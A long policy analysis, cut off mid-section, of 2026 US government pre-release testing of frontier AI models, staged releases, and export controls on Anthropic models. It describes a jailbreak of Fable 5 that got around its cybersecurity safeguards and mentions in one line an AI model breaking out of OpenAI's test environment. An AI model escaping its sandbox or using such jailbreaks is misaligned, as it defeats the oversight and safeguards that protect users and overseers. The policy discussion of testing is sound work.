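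These centres have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu concedes that another layer of review would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

That relationship is also the weak point of the plan. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would depend for income on the department whose judgment they were supposed to check. They could probably still report technical errors, such as a broken task or a badly equipped model, since an NSA official would have little reason to resent it. They would find it harder to tell an important client that its threshold was in the wrong place. The public would not see the disagreement either, unless the department let the assessors publish at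 least an unclassified summary.

The paper also recommends that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions the partners perform. This would give NIST a decision to make about the 2026 system, on which the order only lets it comment.

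## Early access for the government and trusted partners

Section 3(b) of Trump's June order describes a staged release in which a covered model goes first to the government, then to a chosen group of trusted partners, and finally to the public. OpenAI and the administration followed a similar process for the GPT-5.6 models in June and July 2026, before the framework was finished.

### The sequence and the calendar

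A developer begins by asking whether its model is covered. Law firm Latham & Watkins' client briefing, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, tells developers of models with strong cyber skills to expect this step, because the benchmark is classified. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days (the May draft had 90) and agree with them on the trusted partners.

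The 30 days end when partners get the model, so the public can wait a good deal longer. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March:

| Date | Step | Days since government access began |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Developer asks whether the model is covered, if an answer takes two weeks | −14 |
| 30 January | Government access begins | 0 |
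| 1 March | Partners receive the model and the 30 days end | 30 |
| 15 March | Public release | 44 |

The two weeks for officials to answer are a guess, since they have no deadline. Not all of the 44 days are delay, since a developer that is still fixing its model in February loses little by letting officials examine it at the same time. But officials have reportedly asked for models that are almost ready to launch, and a developer loses sales while a finished model waits for a month.

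The text in the Federal Register measures the period of government access back from the date on which developers "plan to release" the model to "other trusted partners". It is unclear whether officials may keep the model for 37 days if that date slips by a week. If a developer wants to skip the partner stage and release the model directly to the public, the text states no end date, although the date of public release would be the sensible one to use.

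### Protecting the model while officials have it

A developer that hands over an unreleased model risks having its weights copied, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying. The order therefore makes government access subject to "appropriate" protections and leaves the details to the framework.

Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms would bar officials from revealing what the model can do or when it will be released. Insider-risk rules would cover people who misuse their authorized access, such as a contractor who copies the weights. Intellectual property terms would keep the developer's methods from competitors, some of which also work for the government. The order also mentions limits on "use", which could matter a great deal with the NSA, since it might otherwise be tempted to keep a good hacking model for its own operations.

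According to Axios, the unpublished framework has the models stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. It also limits access by "employees" during the review. Axios did not specify whose employees, but Nolan takes the word to mean the developer's own. If so, this would demand much more than anything in the order, since laboratories use their unreleased models for research. The limit could reduce the chance of an accident like the July breakout from OpenAI's test environment, but only for the last few weeks before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months.

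### The staged release of GPT-5.6

By late June, OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month, including at White House meetings with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer.

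The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman also spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

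On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 companies. They could use the models through its programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, while ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI had agreed to it as a short-term step because it believed this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

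CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the models to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began and roughly six weeks after it first showed them to officials.

A White House official denied giving any green light, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. That accurately describes the order. But Smillie (2026) reported on launch day, in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not describe them. He thought government testing was good as long as the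 process was "understandable, fair and quick".

The GPT-5.6 release had stages similar to those in section 3(b) and took about as long, but different people ran it. Section 3 gives the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the Commerce Department only advisory roles, yet their offices made the request and did the known testing. Nobody could have designated GPT-5.6 as covered, because the NSA's threshold was not due until August. Officials also kept testing after partners had the model, when the order's access period would already have ended.

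### What officials can test in 30 days

The month of previews may have been mostly briefings and demonstrations, so it is weak evidence of what testers can do with a month of real access. CAISI's extra testing of GPT-5.6 is better evidence, and it took less than two weeks.

Testers can deal with a weakness quickly once they know about it, as an 18-day episode at Anthropic that June shows. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and the government responded on 12 June with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reviewed the researchers' report and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested both the old and new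 safeguards.

Looking for weaknesses that nobody has reported takes far more work. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards. There are 720 hours in 30 days, so a government team that wanted to repeat this would need about

700,000 / 720 ≈ 970

chips running day and night. At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour, that would cost just over $1 million, or a tenth of CAISI's annual budget, for a single model. OpenAI also hired outside experts to attack the model by hand, and they were still at it when the preview began.

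An attack that never works in a large test may still succeed after release. If testers try it n times without success, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, the attack might still work once in a thousand tries, so users who make a million attempts could succeed up to a thousand times.

The government had apparently seen Anthropic's model before release, yet became alarmed three days after its release. The law firm HSF Kramer says the preview came after the order was signed on 2 June. If so, it lasted at most a week, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. With another three weeks, testers might have found the bypass. However, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so testers might have come across the bypass and thought it harmless.

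Thirty days therefore seems enough to run a prepared benchmark, try known attacks and check a fix. It is probably too short for a new trial with human volunteers, unless researchers have recruited and trained them and prepared everything else before they receive the model.

### How officials and companies chose the partners

OpenAI sent the government a list of customers for GPT-5.6 and got feedback on it. Its executives said they could not give details of how the White House approved the customers, according to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Altman wrote in a memo to staff, reported by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public statement instead described partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials were only told the names. The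 memo is the better evidence because it fits what the executives said about the list.

The list had legal force for Mythos 5. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could regain access to the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter named more than 100 institutions, including large companies and government agencies. These institutions no longer needed an export licence for the model, even for their foreign employees. Companies not named in the annex still needed one, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, a Reuters story published by Hiru News.

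Many of the approved organisations already belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's own early-access programme. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month. If that figure is right, a large share of them were not on the approved list, but the Reuters story gives Glasswing only about 100 members.

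Two details hint at how the recipients were chosen. Anthropic described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", and Semafor reported that American officials had worried about an earlier Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. A bank that was left out could not tell from this why another bank got in, how to apply or whether it could appeal. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

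The government continued to influence the list after the export controls ended. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on access for its remaining American and foreign Glasswing partners.

In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that partners in future releases would need explicit government approval. One of its unnamed sources said the White House would control these approvals through Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws. The order does not give the clearinghouse this role, and a White House official told CNBC that the companies alone decided the scope of their releases. After the August briefing on the framework, outsiders still did not know who the trusted partners would be.

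### Releases since the framework

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after officials completed the framework. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-5.6 had not reached that level, yet the announced wait for ordinary customers was weeks for GPT-5.6 and only days for Astra.

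OpenAI first released Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its own access programme, and gave the model's strongest hacking capabilities only to a small group of trusted testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes an earlier slowdown to safety testing that OpenAI added after realising how capable the model might be. Ramkumar had reported in August that OpenAI was holding back its latest tools while the administration completed the framework. These explanations could both be true, but neither shows that officials had Astra for a 30-day review or approved the first customers.

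Anthropic also kept its own access programme. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organisations "through our verification programs". Fable 5.2, the model's more heavily safeguarded counterpart, went on general release in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days. It is unclear whether either went through section 3(b). CNBC had reported in July that the future of Glasswing and Daybreak was in doubt, but companies were evidently still running access programmes in the autumn, and officials may have had a say in which organisations were included.

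Release documents provide only limited evidence of whether the framework is working. Any government testing they mention could have taken place under CAISI's older agreements with the companies, and they might omit government access because of the framework's nondisclosure terms. VandeHei's December report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models suggests that much of the contact is not made public. Good evidence would require a company to name the framework, or to give the dates of access and the agency involved.

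### Those without early access

Most businesses use frontier models but don't build them. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, point out that a delay gives nobody an advantage if it affects everyone equally. A delay is a problem when a competitor is a trusted partner, or when a business urgently needs something in the new version. If the new model fixes a known bug, customers will keep running into the bug until the model is released, and a small company may have to take engineers off other projects to work around it. Hayes and colleagues advise companies not to plan around having a new model on its first day, and to build products that can switch to another model.

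Being a trusted partner is also worth money. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in an Indian policy newsletter, that the government's part in choosing partners turns cooperation into a competitive asset for developers. Small developers are badly placed to compete for this advantage. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the August briefing might not volunteer their models because they knew too little about the framework. Makers of open models avoid the wait, which could help them catch up. But Nolan reports a worry among smaller and open-source laboratories that the framework will entrench closed models that look "government-approved".

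Early access is meant to help defenders, but a long partner stage can hold back defenders who aren't partners. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, more than a hundred cyber and technology executives wrote to the administration that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. How much a staged release has the same effect depends on the partners. Companies that make widely used software protect millions of customers without access to the model when they fix their products, while a bank that fixes its own systems mainly protects itself.

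Foreign customers have been less certain of access than American ones. OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week of its preview, but Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 after more than 100 American institutions had regained access. HSF Kramer describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company that said its business had suffered when its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models.

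Allied governments had been dealing directly with the companies. In April, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI was arranging access to an earlier hacking model for members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under section 3(b), American officials would help choose such partners. In August, it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

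*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office the legal power to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under published rules. But laboratories are reluctant to give a regulator access. RUSI expects American restrictions to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese, and points out that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. It doubts that most countries can become fully independent. But even a partial shift would move some of America's allies onto models that neither they nor Washington can examine before release.

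## What compels a company to take part

Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to show its model to the government. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a separate legal power to make Anthropic withdraw two models already on sale. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model now has to consider that power as well as the order.

### The Defense Production Act

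Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on their models. Congress passed the act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get the materials and equipment they needed. It lets the president put defence contracts first and demand reports and records from companies where he needs them to administer the act. The Commerce Department has long used the power to demand reports to survey industry, for instance to find out whether American suppliers could make enough of some part for the military.

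Biden's use of the act went well beyond that kind of survey. His order justified the reports as a way to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Availability is a normal concern of the act, but officials wanted the reports mainly because the models might be dangerous, not because they feared a shortage. Companies also had to keep reporting, whereas a survey usually ends when they return the form. Opponents could add that the Supreme Court now expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic importance, although reporting is a fairly light burden. No court ruled on these objections before Trump revoked the order.

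The act would be a weaker basis for holding back a model. It forbids the president to use his powers over contracts and materials to control "the general distribution of any material in the marketplace" unless he finds the material scarce and essential to national defence. A developer can offer a model to as many customers as it has chips to serve, so a finding of scarcity would be hard to defend. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the 2018 export control law has no expiry date. The purpose of that law is also to restrict who may receive something.

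### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, quotes its central demand: until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or giving any "foreign person" access to them anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were needed. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

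Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the ban also covered people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of Anthropic's staff. That evening the company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

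Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. A few weeks earlier it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Semafor describes intense daily talks after that. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to some American institutions. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what this meant.

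Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce cleared Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same time, but according to the Atlantic Council, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

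Section 3 of the June order only invites developers to cooperate before a release. After 18 days of export controls, Anthropic had promised to cooperate on its future models before their release. Officials negotiated the agreement in private, so the next developer cannot easily tell what officials would expect of it.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The one Amazon's researchers found got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

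The administration's case comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates that officials learned of the jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner" and asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By this account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks thought the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon. An unnamed senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

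Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its statement describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, this turned up a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find one eventually, but it argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

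Anthropic's account of the flaw's severity has more support. The company named a rival model that outsiders could try, and more than a hundred security and technology executives objected to the withdrawal. The government has published no evidence that the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks believed. But Anthropic's statement does not address the claim that officials had asked for a fix without success. If they had, they may have been reacting as much to the company's refusal to negotiate as to the jailbreak.

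Four members of the House, two from each party, tried to settle these points. In a letter to Lutnick published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked when officials had first raised concerns, whether officials had asked for a voluntary pause, which tests they had relied on, and whether the department had judged other models by the same standard. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly eased the controls.

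### From a chatbot to an export

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions he cited, which fit together in four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. BIS does this through a set of rules called the Export Administration Regulations.
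2. Under one of those rules, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, BIS can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for specific exports. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment.
3. The act also allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, 50 U.S.C. 4817, gives informing a person that they need a licence as an example.
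4. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. With this "deemed export" rule, Lutnick could claim authority over Anthropic's foreign employees and its foreign users in America.

BIS had sent "is informed" letters before, often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

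That breadth is hard to reconcile with rule 744.22. According to BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, the rule applies where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in one of a few countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela. A Canadian law firm is very unlikely to pose that risk. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name, and Lutnick did mention "diversion risks" in his letter of 26 June. But his first letter identified no military-intelligence use of the models. BIS must also review licence applications under the rule with a "presumption of denial", so Lutnick was inviting Anthropic to apply for a licence that BIS would normally refuse.

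Section 4817 has conditions too. Interim controls can cover only technology that agencies have identified through a joint process, which must include a public comment period. The House members asked whether Commerce had gone through this process. The section also bars controls on anything exempt under part of the emergency economic powers statute, including "informational materials" such as publications and films. Section 4817 incorporates this exemption by reference, although the Harvard essay describes it as a limit that the export regulations lack. It is unsettled whether a model or its answers would qualify for the exemption.

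The most basic objection is that letting a foreigner use Fable does not "release" the model's technology. The user receives answers, but never the model's weights or source code. BIS stated in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed export rule still exempts that version.

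Rozenshtein also suggests treating some of the model's answers as controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyber weapon might qualify. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute. Rozenshtein points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The members who voted for it presumably doubted that existing law covered it.

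The letter probably had a sound legal basis for one small group, Anthropic's foreign employees who could handle the model weights. For nearly everyone else who lost access, the legal basis was weak. Biden's officials had created a simpler alternative by putting model weights on the list of controlled items, but Trump's BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025 because it "stifled American innovation".

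### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company asked the court to throw out the directive, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under both the export control act and the emergency powers statute, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

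The court never ruled because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains open, and Commerce can use the same theory again.

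A future challenger would face a difficult case even with good arguments. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. When FedEx challenged the department's enforcement of the act, it therefore had to show that officials had plainly exceeded their powers, and the D.C. Circuit (2022) ruled against it. Courts have since become less willing to accept agencies' readings of vague statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, expects this change to expose BIS to more challenges, because the bureau relies on broad terms such as "national security". But the Supreme Court based the change on the same judicial review law from which the 2018 act exempts export control decisions, so it is uncertain how much the change would help a challenger.

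The government also has the advantage of time. Anthropic had an hour and a half to obey. It got its models back within three weeks by negotiating, whereas a court could easily have taken longer.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that developers in the United States now need the government's consent to release a model, although no law requires a licence. It bases this argument on a sequence of events: Commerce imposed the export controls in June, OpenAI agreed two weeks later to limit its release of GPT-5.6, and the White House then completed a framework that it would not publish. The article treats the export controls as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models".

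It also calls them a stark contradiction of the June order's promise not to create a licence. This goes too far, because clause 3(c) limits only section 3. Lutnick relied on a 2018 act, and the same letter could have been sent if the June order had never been signed.

These replies show that the administration did not break its own order, but not whether a developer can release a model over officials' objections. The table lists the main cases in 2026 in which officials reportedly tried to restrict a model or a line of research.

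| Case | What officials did | Known legal force | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Asked for a fix or withdrawal, according to Sacks; then required a licence for foreign access | Export control letter | Refused the request, according to Sacks; obeyed the letter |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Asked for a limited preview | None | Agreed, while objecting to the process as a long-term default |
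| Several unnamed models | Rejected them or pulled them back, according to VandeHei | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cryptography research, autumn | Asked for a pause, according to press reports that the NSA disputes | None reported | Announced restrictions but no pause |

Fable 5 is the most informative case. If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a request, and within hours the government replaced the request with an order backed by criminal penalties. The Center for American Progress says it is "certain" that OpenAI took note. That is a reasonable guess, although OpenAI gave other reasons for agreeing.

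The record supports a narrower claim than the think tank's. Officials can stop a model from a leading American developer if it alarms them, and developers know this. A licensing system would also involve routine approval, and there is no public evidence that later models such as GPT-6 Astra needed it. VandeHei reports that the NSA "occasionally" slows unreleased models, which he says is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the arrangement, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". If other journalists confirmed his report, it would strengthen the think tank's claim.

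### An emergency power without criteria

Several critics accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a model. Anthropic's statement of 12 June endorsed a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier for such a power, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

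Critics complain that officials acted without stated criteria. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, applies the traditional tests that people should be able to know the rules and adjust their conduct in advance, and that officials should stay within clear authority. The public learned of the decision from Anthropic, and developers had little reason to expect that export controls would apply to a chatbot. Frazier adds that the government should treat like cases alike, so if advanced hacking skill was the problem, other laboratories should have received letters too. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to send any. Two weeks later officials did get OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, but only by request.

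The Atlantic Council proposes limits on this kind of emergency action. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review and the point at which a repairable bug becomes a national security emergency. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

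The written finding would have made the most difference in June, because it would have given Anthropic and Congress something specific to dispute. The 30-day limit would not have brought Fable back sooner, since Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, but it might have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks. A duty to show *ongoing* harm could be too strict, because officials who discover that a model can disable hospital computers should not have to wait until someone uses it that way.

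The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if a disclosure can lead to enforcement. The voluntary framework has the same problem, because a developer that gives the government early access may be giving officials the evidence for an export control letter. But a developer that stays out risks getting the same letter after launch, when withdrawing the model costs far more. The second risk probably matters more for the largest American companies, whose models are prominent enough that officials will examine them anyway, while a smaller developer might sensibly decide not to take part.

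### The government as customer

The government can also pressure developers by preferring to buy from suppliers that submit their models for testing. It doesn't need a licensing law to do this.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far an agency may go when a supplier refuses its terms. Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Gulf Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. The government usually reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and it can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that Hegseth had praised Claude as "exquisite" a week before the designation and that the military was still using it. The lawsuit was still under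 way in the summer.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a risk had nothing to do with pre-release testing, and Rozenshtein considers it legally dubious. It still affected how people interpreted the export controls in June. Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, which made it harder for the Commerce Department to present its letter as a purely technical decision. Commerce kept its testing agreement with Anthropic, but cooperating with one Commerce office evidently did not protect the company from the Pentagon, or even from another office at Commerce.

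### The request to pause cryptography research

The most recent reported case concerned research, which section 3 of the order does not cover. Over the summer and autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 3 December the New York Times, relying on unnamed people, reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause this work. The agency reportedly wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story.

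VandeHei also reported that the administration had requested a pause, but could not establish whether all the laboratories had complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results and use them to break encryption. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on these reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That statement could be true even if the agency had asked for a halt to one line of research.

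The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. They had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. But they defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

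It is unclear from this whether the companies refused the request, reached a compromise or paused without announcing it. The White House promoted the statement on X, which suggests that officials were satisfied, at least in public. Nobody has reported any penalty, or that the NSA cited a statute when it made the request. But BIS has controlled exports of encryption tools for decades, so officials who wanted to turn such a request into an order could try another letter like the one they sent on 12 June.

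## What the government publishes, and what it withholds

To judge the 2026 testing system, an outsider would need to see the benchmark and its threshold, the terms of the voluntary framework, and each model's results. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process, including the threshold, but not the framework. It lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers, but does not mention sharing them with the public. By early November 2026 the administration had published neither the framework nor a test report on any American model.

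### The pause on CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the pause was meant to last while agencies carried out the order.

At least one Republican senator, Ted Budd of North Carolina, took the report seriously enough to object. On 26 June Budd (2026) wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House officials for cyber policy and science, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's part in testing and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued that other researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

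Three weeks later, on 17 July, CAISI released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model. NIST has since listed a joint assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute and an item on the successor model, GLM-5.3. Either the pause was short or it never applied to Chinese models. The reports may have become narrower, though. In August, Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask about CAISI's "recent cessation" of publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

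CAISI's full 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is a good example of what a government evaluation can tell the public. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It placed models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance, and a model 200 points higher has about a 76% chance.

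CAISI also found that the model's safeguards let it help write exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The model resisted hijacking and jailbreak attempts better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI warned that anyone running a private copy could get around the safeguards. A company choosing a model could use these findings, but it has no comparable report from its own government on the American models it is more likely to buy.

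### From a shared draft to a private framework

In late July the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sent back joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the companies asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

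In an A/B test, a company compares two versions of a product, often by giving them to different groups of users. Depending on its wording, this concession could let a developer test a model on some of its customers before officials had reviewed it. Users and smaller competitors might have wanted to comment on that, but there are no reports that either group saw the draft.

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the official would not describe its contents and said the White House was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. Officials briefed invited companies the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions then told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported the same decision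 that evening in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

People familiar with the meeting also told Semafor that officials planned to promote the framework at a public event later in August, though they were declining to publish it. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it was withholding the framework.

### The requests and the lawsuit

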